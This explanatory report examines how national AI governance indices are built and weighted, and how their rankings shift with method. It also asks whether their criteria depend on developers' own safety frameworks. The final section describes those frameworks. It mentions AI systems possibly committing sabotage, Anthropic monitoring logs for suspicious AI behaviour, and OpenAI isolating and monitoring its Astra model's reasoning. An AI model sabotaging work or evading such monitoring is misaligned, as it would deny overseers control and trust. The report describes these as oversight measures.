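# National AI governance indices: how they are built, and whether they are independent of AI developers' own standards

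## What is a national AI governance index, and how is one made?

A national AI governance index scores, and usually ranks, countries on how well they control artificial intelligence through rules, institutions and enforcement. It is a composite index, which means that its publisher scales, weights and combines many separate measures, called indicators, into a single score for each country. A typical indicator is whether a country has a binding AI law. The best-known composite index is probably the Human Development Index, which the United Nations introduced in 1990 to combine health, education and income in one number.

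Rankings of countries on AI go back less than a decade. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) traces them to a 2017 article in which Yoav Shoham called for a factual record of each country's investment, research output and technical achievement. Stanford University's AI Index followed later that year. Puerta Pereira compares nine AI indices that existed by September 2025. Two cover only governance, and three cover both governance and development.

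A rank condenses a large body of evidence into something a minister or an editor can use. When the consultancy Oxford Insights published its Government AI Readiness Index 2025, Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's rise from 76th place to 60th, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*. Cruz (2025), in the news story *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported that country's rise to 49th of 195. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who produced the index, write that national governments, UNESCO and the G20 use it as a benchmark. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, want their results to show donors and international organisations where governments most lack capacity. Indices also use one another's data. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's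 Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes its data on national AI strategies partly from Oxford Insights, and warns that the data record what governments have published, not what they have carried out.

Both news stories compare the 2025 edition with the one before. Between the two editions, Oxford Insights changed what the index measures, from how ready a government is to use AI in public services to how far it can harness AI to benefit the public. It also went from about 40 indicators in three pillars (groups of related indicators) to 69 in six. Kazakhstan's sixteen-place change may be due partly to changes in the country and partly to the new method, and the ranking alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

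These indices grade governments, but AI companies partly shape what is measured. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Legislators have begun to attach legal duties to these documents. For example, California's SB 53, which Stanford HAI lists among the main policy events of 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. An index that credits a government for such a law may indirectly be crediting standards the developers set themselves.

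### Capacity, readiness and governance

An "AI index" can measure a country's capacity to build AI, its readiness to use AI, or its governance of AI. A country can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, it can host companies that train leading models but have few binding rules for them. Peru is not a leading builder of models, but it has a decree that Adams and colleagues count as binding across several areas of AI governance, including a ban on manipulative uses.

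Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is mainly a capacity index. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej et al., 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI within a country, and most of the tool's indicators measure things like patents, private investment, notable models and supercomputers. WITSA (2026), an alliance of technology-industry associations, has a more recent capacity index that scores 105 economies on 83 indicators. The Oxford Insights index and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index measure readiness. The clearest governance indices are the Global Index on Responsible AI, the AI and Democratic Values Index (Center for AI and Digital Policy, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, 2025), and the Africa AI Governance Index, which the Kenyan organisation Lawyers Hub announced in *Bridging the Gap* (2026).

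An index's name is a poor guide to which of the three it measures. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) has "governance" in its name but makes a country's level of AI development one of its four pillars. High-income countries average 48 on the development pillar and middle-income countries 24. On a plain average of all four pillars, high-income countries lead by 55 to 45. Without the development pillar, they lead by 57 to 52, so roughly half of the gap in the overall score comes from AI development. Zeng and colleagues defend the design with the principle that governance should match development. That would be a good reason to judge countries with large AI industries more strictly, but including development in the score makes it easier for those countries to score well.

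The IMF index has a dimension called "Regulation and Ethics", but neither of the two entries Puerta Pereira lists under it concerns AI law. One is how well the legal framework adapts to digital business models, and the other is a general measure of government effectiveness and accountability. The OECD.AI Index is broader still. OECD (2026) built it to track how countries implement its own Recommendation on AI, which has five policy areas: research and development, an inclusive AI ecosystem, the governance and policy environment, skills and the labour market, and international co-operation. A country could score well on that index mostly by spending on research.

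The table below sets out the main indices, with most entries taken from their publishers. The IMF row and the count of twelve metrics for the AI and Democratic Values Index come from Puerta Pereira. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the release in which Stanford's tool changed. The tool's new count of 23 scoring indicators, down from 42, comes from AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026.

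| Index | Publisher | Edition | Countries | Indicators | Stated purpose | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Oxford Insights | December 2025, revised January 2026 | 195 | 69 | Assess how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | None named in the acknowledgements |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance | 2026 (second) | 135 | 38 | Support accountability, policy learning and public action | Canada's International Development Research Centre; UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office; smaller sums from the Government of Canada and the Inter-American Development Bank |
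| AGILE Index 2025 | Center for Long-term AI, Beijing-AISI and two other Beijing research bodies | July 2025 (pre-release) | 40 | 43 | Depict national governance capacity and help governments find gaps | China's National Science and Technology Major Project; Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD | February 2026 | OECD members | 28 | Assess how countries implement the OECD Recommendation on AI | Grant from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |
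| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | November 2025 | 36 | 23 | Compare AI vibrancy across countries | — |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 2023 | 174 | 28 | Assess countries' preparedness for AI | — |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy | April 2025 (fifth) | 80 | 12 | Compare national AI policies, assess progress, identify trends | — |
| Africa AI Governance Index 2026 | Lawyers Hub | 2026 | 54 | 80 | Diagnose AI governance across all African states | — |

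*A dash means funder not established.*

Sources can differ on how many indicators an index has. Fattorini and colleagues report 29 for the IMF index, while Puerta Pereira reports 28. Fattorini and colleagues explain that some people count a per-capita version of a measure as a separate indicator.

### From a concept to a ranking

The standard manual for composite indices is a handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026), which measures how prepared countries are for possibly sentient AI, describes the manual as a ten-step checklist, running from a theoretical framework to the display of results. For AI indices, the process can be condensed to eight steps: defining the concept, choosing indicators, collecting evidence, filling gaps, scaling, weighting, combining and publishing.

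Defining what to measure affects an index's results more than any later step. Adams and colleagues start from human rights and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and divide "responsible AI" into five dimensions: trust and safety, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and the public sector's own use of AI. The Lawyers Hub starts from the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, the Malabo Convention (the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection) and African ethical traditions such as Ubuntu. Two teams with these starting points could use the same statistics with equal care and still rank countries differently.

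Index makers then have to choose indicators for the concept, which may represent it only loosely. In the 2024 version of Stanford's tool, the "Responsible AI" pillar consisted of the number of papers on the subject that a country's researchers submitted to six academic conferences. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledged that such counts do not fully represent a country's record, and gave the pillar a lower weight. They kept it partly to encourage researchers to develop a better measure. Every index is limited in this way by the data available. The IMF built its index from data that eight other institutions already held, some of it from surveys of perceptions. As a result, its measure of a country's preparedness for AI includes postal reliability.

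Collecting evidence takes much less work when the numbers already exist, but governance indices mostly need people to read laws. Adams and colleagues used a researcher for each of the 135 countries, questionnaires with up to 382 questions, and a review team to collect 68,138 data points on activity between November 2023 and September 2025. The Lawyers Hub used 97 fellows to score 80 indicators in each of 54 states, which makes 4,320 scores. The makers of an index must also decide what counts as evidence. Adams and colleagues accepted three EU laws, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, as binding frameworks for every EU country on ten indicators. Between the first and second editions, they recorded 76 cases in which protections became enforceable. The AI Act accounts for 51 of them, so counting only national statutes would have excluded most of the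 measured progress.

Some countries will lack data for some indicators. A builder can drop the indicator, drop the country, count the missing value as zero, or estimate it, which statisticians call imputation. Zeng and colleagues estimate missing values from a country's past results and correlations between indicators. This is sensible, but it makes part of a poorly documented country's score a guess based on how similar countries usually do. Missing evidence can also leave a powerful country ranked too low. Iida and colleagues say China would probably stand higher in their ranking if outsiders could see more of what its government does.

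Indicators arrive in different units, such as a yes or no, a number of laws or a percentage. Builders therefore scale them to a common range, most simply with the min–max formula:

$$x' = 100 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Here $x$ is the country's raw value, and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in the sample. Suppose countries have between 0 and 10 AI laws. A country with six scores 60. If the leader then passes ten more, the same six laws score 30. Builders can avoid this by fixing the end points in advance, but they must then define a perfect result.

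Weights say how much each scaled indicator counts. The usual way to combine them is a weighted average. For country $c$ with $n$ indicators,

$$S_c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x'_{ic}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

where $x'_{ic}$ is the country's scaled result on indicator $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that indicator. The Global Index on Responsible AI does this in layers. Within each of the five dimensions, AI policy counts for 60%, the engagement of civil society organisations for 10%, and enabling conditions such as the rule of law for 30%. A country with 50, 80 and 60 on these gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 56 for the dimension. The five dimensions then count equally.

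An indicator's share of the final score is the product of the weights at each layer. "Safety and Security" is one of four policy indicators under trust and safety, so it carries 0.2 × 0.6 × ¼, or 3%. A country's share of low-carbon energy is one of two enabling conditions under ethics and sustainability, so it carries 0.2 × 0.3 × ½, which is also 3%. Probably nobody decided that a country's energy mix should matter exactly as much as its rules on AI safety, since the equality results from how the weights multiply.

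An average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A country with 90 on one indicator and 10 on another averages 50, the same as a country with 50 on both. A geometric mean (the square root of the product, for two indicators) would give the uneven country 30. The AI and Democratic Values Index has the same problem. According to Puerta Pereira, each of its twelve questions earns 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no, so a country with six yeses and six noes scores the same as one with twelve answers of partly. Adams and colleagues worried about governments that write good rules but abuse AI themselves. They subtracted a penalty from the scores of 35 countries where they found credible evidence that the government had deployed AI systems of unacceptable risk, but they concede that a serious violator may still score fairly well.

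How publishers present their results affects how people read them. Zeng and colleagues sort countries into tiers with cut-offs at 50 and 60, so a fraction of a point can change a country's label. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* lets readers change the weights and describes the defaults as the team's own assessment of what matters. Adams and colleagues mostly report counts, such as the 55 countries that have a framework on children's rights, because turning evidence into scores involves "conceptual choices" that readers may not see. Publishers also revise their rankings. Cruz, working from Oxford Insights' December release, had China in sixth place, but the version that replaced it in January puts China eighth.

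### Values and neutrality

Indices differ in how they treat labour policy. The IMF index counts flexible wage-setting, and the extent to which the market determines pay, towards a country's preparedness for AI. The Global Index on Responsible AI gives credit for labour protections and compliance with labour rights. A country that moved from national to firm-level wage bargaining might therefore rise on the first and fall on the second. More data would not settle which index was right, because they reflect different views of what a good response to AI is.

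The indices disagree in the same way about legislation. Zeng and colleagues lowered the United States' score after it repealed Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order on AI safety, and the country lost first place to China. Iida and colleagues accept that a government may reach similar goals by soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary programmes without legal force. They call their own framework "normative", and the word fits all of these frameworks. Even giving every item the same weight is a judgment that they all matter equally, and no index can produce a total score without some judgment of this kind.

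An index always reflects values, but it can still be neutral in a narrower sense if an independent body makes it, its criteria and evidence are independent of the parties it judges, and its results hold under other reasonable choices about how to build it.

A body is independent if nobody with a stake in the ranking controls its money, staff or decisions. Adams and colleagues come fairly close to independence in their decisions: governments had no say in whether the index covered them, and the team made the final decisions on method. The OECD's position is more awkward, because delegates from member governments discussed drafts of the paper that sets out how the OECD will measure those governments. Chinese public money paid for the AGILE Index, and China came first in 2025. That justifies checking the score, though it does not show that the score is wrong. Anybody can check the stated reason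 for the change in first place, which is the American repeal.

Independence of criteria and evidence is a separate matter, and it involves developers as well as the ranked countries. An index judges governments directly and developers indirectly, because the rules that earn a country points are largely rules about what developers must do. If a rule's content or its threshold for compliance came from a developer's framework, that developer has helped set the criteria by which it is judged. The evidence also lacks independence if an assessor relies on a company's own account of its safety work to decide whether a law is having any effect. Adams and colleagues state that their index does not directly assess the conduct of AI companies. That limits what the index claims to show, but company standards could still enter through the laws it counts.

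An index's results are robust if a country's standing stays roughly the same under other reasonable choices of weights, scales and methods for filling gaps in the data. Published indices differ considerably, with China first in the AGILE Index and eighth in the Oxford Insights index, though part of that gap exists because the two indices measure different things.

A publisher can be neutral in one respect but not another. A charity that takes no industry money can still copy its criteria from a company's policy, perhaps without knowing where they came from. A ranking can stay the same under every set of weights and still depend on developers' standards, if all its AI safety indicators draw on the same developers' frameworks.

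## How much does a country's rank depend on the method?

A country's rank can depend heavily on the method, as the loose agreement among existing indices suggests. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025; revised version published by the Inter-American Development Bank, March 2026) compared seven of them. Five mainly measure capacity or readiness: Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, Stanford's vibrancy tool, the Oxford Insights index, the IMF index and the OECD's Going Digital Toolkit, which covers digital policy in general. The average correlation among these five was 47%. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered the average to 33%.

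### What the correlations measure

For each pair of indices, Levy Yeyati took the countries that both cover and calculated the Pearson correlation between their scores:

$$r = \frac{\sum_c (x_c-\bar x)(y_c-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_c (x_c-\bar x)^2\,\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}}$$

Here $x_c$ and $y_c$ are country $c$'s scores on the two indices, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. $r$ is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The 47% is the simple average of $r$ over all ten pairs. When $r$ is 0.47, one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other (0.47 squared).

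The correlations behind the average vary widely. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices correlate at 0.93, and the Tortoise and Stanford indices at 0.88. But the Tortoise index and the OECD toolkit correlate at only 0.05, and the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford's tool at −0.44. Adding the last two of the seven indices raises the number of pairs from 10 to 21, and the correlations for those eleven new pairs must average only about 0.20.

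These figures may reflect more than disagreement between the indices, because the editions date from 2023 to 2025 and cover different countries. Stanford's tool covers 36 countries, most of them fairly advanced in AI, and correlations tend to be lower when the countries are similar. The Oxford Insights and IMF indices both run from the richest countries to the poorest, and almost any two measures of development would correlate well over that range. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves $r$ unchanged, so the use of different scales (0–1 and 0–100) can't lower the correlations, although Levy Yeyati suggests it may.

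Levy Yeyati's appendix compares the indices' governance components separately, and these mostly correlate more strongly than the headline figures. Oxford Insights' governance component correlates at 0.85 with the IMF's and at 0.79 with that of the Global Index on Responsible AI. The IMF's and the Global Index's correlate at 0.78. These results seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that the Global Index barely correlates with the others. The exception is the AGILE Index, whose pillar on governance instruments (strategies, laws, standards and so on) correlates at only 0.15 with Oxford Insights' governance component and at 0.54 with the Global Index's. Components with similar labels can also produce different results. For example, six of the indices have a component on innovation and research, and those components correlate at 0.58 on average.

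Levy Yeyati also reports how much each country's rank varies across the seven indices. The United States varies by 4 places, the United Kingdom by 12, Estonia by 30, China by 31 and India by 61. These spreads are a cruder measure than the correlations because the lists differ in length. India's worst rank is 65th in the IMF index, which covers more than 170 countries, but its rank of 34th in the AGILE Index is relatively lower because that index covers only 40.

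### Five problems, and investing for the index

Levy Yeyati blames the disagreement on five structural problems:

1. The indices define AI readiness differently. For example, Stanford's tool gives weight to research, and the Oxford Insights index to whether a government could put AI into its services.
2. They have blind spots in their data. Published strategies and patents are easy to count, whereas a mobile-money network or a health service documented only in Portuguese may not register.
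3. They lag behind the technology, and they update on different schedules.
4. They apply one framework to countries as different as Norway and Nigeria.
5. They carry political assumptions about what kind of AI future is desirable, and these influence what governments do.

The IDB's version renames the fifth problem "misalignment with systemic transformation" but keeps the warning that countries may "invest for the index". A government that wants a better rank will do what earns points, whether or not its citizens need it. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy, for instance, aims to put the country among the top 15 in AI. Levy Yeyati also mentions Latin American governments that published AI strategies, often in English, with almost no budget to carry them out.

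The evidence for this is anecdotal, and the paper doesn't show that any government diverted money because of a ranking. But the scoring rules make the worry plausible. In the AGILE Index, a country with a national AI strategy gets 100 points on one indicator, and a country without one gets 0. The same document can earn 100 points on each of three other indicators if it contains a plan of action, mentions training and addresses ethics. All 40 countries in the index now have a strategy. A published draft of a comprehensive AI law earns 50 points, the same score South Korea's law received after parliament passed it but before it took effect. A government could therefore get half marks by publishing a bill it never intends to pass.

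Levy Yeyati is less convincing when he argues that the indices undervalue Latin America, partly because they overlook rights-based policies such as those of Brazil and Chile. After he adjusts for income per head, countries in the region score 9 points lower than others on the Oxford Insights index. On the Global Index on Responsible AI, which is built around human rights, they score 12.7 points lower, the largest gap among the seven indices. If neglect of rights were the main cause, the gap should be smallest on that index. The regression can't show whether the indices measure the region poorly or the region really is behind, and Levy Yeyati accepts that it trails on every index.

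### What weights and combining rules assume

Two teams can agree on the concept and the data and still rank countries differently. Suppose country A scores 90 on AI law and 30 on enforcement, while country B scores 60 on both.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| Average, 0.6 on law and 0.4 on enforcement | 66 | 60 | A |
| Average, 0.4 on law and 0.6 on enforcement | 54 | 60 | B |
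| Geometric mean, equal weights | 52 | 60 | B |

Each rule determines how far good laws can make up for weak enforcement. In a weighted average with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, two extra points on law always offset a loss of three on enforcement. With the geometric mean, the trade-off depends on the country's scores. For country A, one extra point on enforcement raises the total about as much as three on law. A government in A's position that wanted a higher rank would therefore write more laws if the index used the weighted average, but hire inspectors if it used the geometric mean.

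Which rule is better depends on whether companies obey laws that nobody enforces. If they ignore such laws, A's 90 means little and an average overrates the country. If many companies comply anyway, perhaps because they expect enforcement later, some compensation is reasonable. The scores don't show which of these happens. Oxford Insights allowed full compensation in 2024, when it used arithmetic means at every level of its index, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. Zeng and colleagues also average at every level of the AGILE Index.

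Whether an index uses totals or per capita figures can matter as much. According to AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*, the United States ranks first in Stanford's 2025 tool on the standard measure, but Luxembourg ranks first per capita with 46.84, ahead of Singapore with 43.72 and the United States with 27.29.

### The Tortoise index under other weights

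*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) tests how much these choices matter, using the 2023 edition of Tortoise's Global AI Index, which scores 62 countries on seven criteria. Tortoise weights research at 0.26, commercial ventures at 0.24, talent at 0.15, development at 0.14, infrastructure at 0.11, operating environment at 0.06 and government strategy at 0.04.

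Their first concern was double counting. Research correlates at 0.86 with commercial ventures and at 0.85 with development, so a weighted average may reward the same underlying strength several times. They kept Tortoise's weights but replaced the average with a Choquet integral, a combining rule that allows for interaction between criteria. In the version they used, the score works out as

$$S = \sum_j w_j x_j \;-\; \frac12 \sum_{j<k} I_{jk}\,|x_j - x_k|$$

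where $x_j$ is the country's score on criterion $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $I_{jk}$ describes how criteria $j$ and $k$ interact. If $I_{jk}$ is zero for every pair, the formula is the ordinary weighted average. A positive value treats two criteria as complements and takes points from countries that are uneven across them. A negative value treats them as overlapping, so that a country strong in only one of them loses less. In the example above, B gets 60 whatever the interaction is. With equal weights, A gets 48 if $I$ is 0.4 and 72 if $I$ is −0.4.

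Campello and colleagues set the interactions between criteria from the data, making them more negative where two criteria correlate more strongly. They tried two procedures. Their preferred one, which keeps the adjustments proportional to the correlations, moved South Korea above Canada into fifth place and Germany above Israel into seventh. The other, which made larger adjustments to some pairs, put South Korea fourth, ahead of the United Kingdom, and replaced Finland with India in the top ten. The United States, China and Singapore held the first three places under both.

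This method would need care in a governance index, because two criteria can correlate without measuring the same thing if countries that meet one also tend to meet the other. If law and enforcement correlated strongly across countries, the procedure would treat them as overlapping and raise A's score above 60, even though most people would say a law needs enforcement to work.

Campello and colleagues then replaced Tortoise's weights with many sets of random weights, recorded how often each country outscored each other country, and ranked the countries by these pairwise results. The United States and China stayed first and second. The United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh, while South Korea rose from sixth to fourth and Germany from eighth to fifth. Israel and Switzerland left the top ten. About 30% of all country pairs, more than 500, changed order.

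The United Kingdom did not fall when the random weights kept Tortoise's order of importance, with research first and government strategy last. It stayed fourth, so its rank depends much more on the view that research and commercial ventures matter most than on the exact weights. Fully random weights are not neutral either, because over many draws they give every criterion the same average weight. This raises government strategy from 4% of the score to about 14% on average. Campello and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the relative importance of the criteria.

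Further down the list, moving just 0.01 of weight from operating environment to infrastructure made Canada and South Korea swap places, so a one-rank difference between them means very little.

The Tortoise index measures capacity, and its seven criteria all correlate positively, which limits how much reweighting can change the ranking. Governance indices may be more sensitive to weighting. In the AGILE Index, the pillars for governance environment and governance instruments correlate at −0.34, according to Levy Yeyati's appendix, so shifting weight from one to the other will tend to favour different countries.

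### The United States and China

The United States and China are a useful test because both produce indices and have an interest in the result. The ranks below for the first five indices and AGILE 2025 come from Levy Yeyati. He dates the Oxford Insights figures to 2023, but they probably belong to the 2024 edition, since Statista's *Worldwide government artificial intelligence readiness index* gives a different American score for 2023 and ranks China 16th that year. The first AGILE ranking comes from Zawya's *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*.

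| Index | Made in | Countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2024 | United States | 36 | 1st | 2nd |
| Global AI Index 2024 (Tortoise) | United Kingdom | 83 | 1st | 2nd |
| Government AI Readiness Index, probably 2024 | United Kingdom | over 180 | 1st | 23rd |
| AI Preparedness Index 2023 (IMF) | International body | over 170 | 3rd | 29th |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2024 | International network | 138 | 5th | 32nd |
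| AGILE Index 2024 | China | 14 | 1st | 2nd |
| AGILE Index 2025 | China | 40 | 2nd | 1st |
| AI and Democratic Values Index 2026 | United States | 90 | Tier III of V | Tier IV of V |
| Global AI Governance Index 2026 | China | 40 | 1st | 2nd |

The last two rows are the most recent. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) presented the 2026 edition of the AI and Democratic Values Index, which Rotenberg oversees as director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The centre is American, but it moved the United States down to the third of five tiers, citing the repeal of the 2023 executive order on AI and the country's withdrawal from international commitments. In July 2026, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, released its *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, which ranked the United States first with 77.5 and China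 second with 71.4.

A country's rank depends more on what an index measures than on the publisher's nationality. The American centre marked the United States down and the Fudan team put it first, so index makers do not simply favour their own countries. The United States and China take the top two places in indices that give heavy weight to research, investment and computing power, whether these are published in California, London or Beijing. Both do worse, and China much worse, in indices that give the most weight to rights and democratic oversight. *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on Domination*, a Tech Policy Press article by people involved in the AI and Democratic Values Index, says that ranking technological capacity is not their goal.

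China's rank can also change about as much when one publisher changes its method as it does between publishers. In three editions of the Oxford Insights index, China ranked 16th, 23rd and then eighth, with the rise to eighth coming under the new framework. In the December 2025 release, before a revision put it eighth, China scored 75.55, only 3.5 points more than in the edition where it ranked 23rd.

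However, national interest can affect which concept an index measures. The Fudan index gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Inclusiveness covers the supply of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), how well models handle different languages, and digital infrastructure built for poorer countries. China ranks first on inclusiveness, with 75.1. The release presents the results as proof of a distinctive Chinese approach. *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), a China Daily story on the centre's website, mentions that the central government backs the centre.

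A rough calculation from the published figures gives China an average of 70.2 on the three dimensions other than inclusiveness. The United States scored no more than 75.1 on inclusiveness, so it must average at least 78.3 on the other three. Without inclusiveness, the United States would therefore still rank above China, and its lead would grow from 6.1 points to at least 8.1.

The margin is much smaller in the 2025 AGILE Index, where China leads the United States by 70.1 to 69.9. The repeal of the 2023 executive order lowered the American score on comprehensive AI laws. That indicator is one of three in its dimension, the dimension is one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar is one of four, so the indicator makes up 1/84 of the total score. If the repeal cut the indicator score from 100 to 50, it lowered the US total by about 0.6 points, three times the gap between the two countries. However,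 the methodological appendix still lists the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 on this indicator.

Other choices could have decided first place too. For the 2025 edition, Zeng and colleagues added indicators for public awareness of AI's impact and public trust in AI applications, and surveys show that both are relatively high in China. When scoring legislation, they also count only national laws and regional laws such as the EU's. California's SB 53 therefore adds nothing to the United States' score, while the EU's AI Act gives every member state full marks. By contrast, *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may be supporting the American position in a ranking of democratic and rights-based AI policy. China and the United States are only 0.2 points apart, so their order means little, though none of these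 choices is unreasonable or shows an intention to favour China.

Ranks alone can't show whether an index favors its home country or measures a different concept. Better evidence would come from teams in different countries scoring the same indicators from the same documents. Suppose a Chinese team gives China 75 and the United States 68, while an American team gives both countries 70. The Chinese team puts China 7 points ahead, and the American team puts the two countries level. Different concepts can't explain that disagreement, because both teams used the same indicators and documents. A third team, from a country with no stake in which of the two ranks higher, could help show which team's scores were further off.

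That test would catch biased scoring but not a biased choice of indicators. To detect the second kind of bias, it would help to know whether a team fixed its indicators before it saw the data, and whether later additions tend to favour its home country. Outsiders can also audit an index with a sensitivity test that recomputes the scores without the disputed indicators. I expect most of the gap between the Chinese and the rights-based indices to come from differences in what they set out to measure, but nobody appears to have run the comparison that would settle it.

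### Chatham House's early criticism

In 2023 Chatham House, a London think tank, pointed out many of these problems in the AI indices of the time. It argued that "readiness" and "capacity" are ambiguous and that index makers use inconsistent proxies to measure them. Its main example was the Oxford Insights index, which by its count gave equal weight to ten indicators, so having an AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use. Seven of the ten came from other indices.

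Chatham House also doubted the data. Stanford and Tortoise used LinkedIn profiles, in which people describe their own skills. Stanford's figures on AI adoption by companies came from a voluntary McKinsey survey whose raw data were not public. Counts of "AI players" could count a large research university and a small start-up equally. Citation counts can under-represent researchers in poorer countries. Western institutions compiled most of the indices.

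Later editions and newer indices have addressed some of these criticisms. Oxford Insights now uses 69 indicators and asks a more specific question. This answers the complaint that it measured too little, though adding indicators does not by itself make the concept clearer. Stanford lets readers set their own weights. Newer indices from Beijing and Shanghai, and the Africa AI Governance Index from Kenya's Lawyers Hub, have made the field less Western.

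Index makers have done less to address the complaints about data. Stanford's 2025 tool still uses LinkedIn data to measure talent, according to AIgazine. Indices also still borrow from other indices. For example, the AGILE Index's measure of overall governance readiness draws on eight existing ones, including the Human Development Index. Two indices that share sources will tend to agree even if the sources are wrong, so the 0.93 correlation between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices may partly reflect shared sources.

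Chatham House objected most broadly to the idea of an AI race, which it thought could lead governments to neglect ethics to gain an advantage. An index that ranks countries can't fully answer that objection. Levy Yeyati instead proposes a scorecard without a ranking, in which each country picks modules that match its priorities and measures its progress against its own goals. In June 2026 the IDB approved $600,000 for a project of this kind, *Adaptive AI Readiness Scorecard for Latin America and the Caribbean* (2026). Without a ranking, governments would have less reason to invest just to do well on the index. But in Levy Yeyati's design governments also set their own weights, and the regional institutions that support them do not score them, so a government could leave out the tests it expects to fail.

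## What do developers' safety frameworks take for granted, and how did they become law?

Levy Yeyati's scorecard would let governments choose their own tests, as AI developers already do. In a frontier safety framework, a company decides which severe risks to track, how dangerous a model must be before it needs extra safeguards, and whether those safeguards are good enough. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The EU and three American states have since adopted rules that rely on documents like these and carry over some of the companies' assumptions.

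### How a framework works

Each framework centres on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. The company tests a new model, compares the results with the threshold, and adds protections if the model has reached it or might have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
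- A model could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon, with effects at least on the scale of COVID-19.
- People rely so heavily on AI systems, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

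For known weapons, the safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For automated AI research, Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

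The research threshold is the only one of the four that includes a number. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady overall pace does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools.

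OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its two levels are High and Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar design and calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its September 2025 version covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

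All three companies make the final decision internally. Anthropic's staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

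### One threshold, from test to release

OpenAI's Astra is a well-documented case of a model reaching a threshold. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. That doubt was enough to trigger stricter controls. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and set up automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

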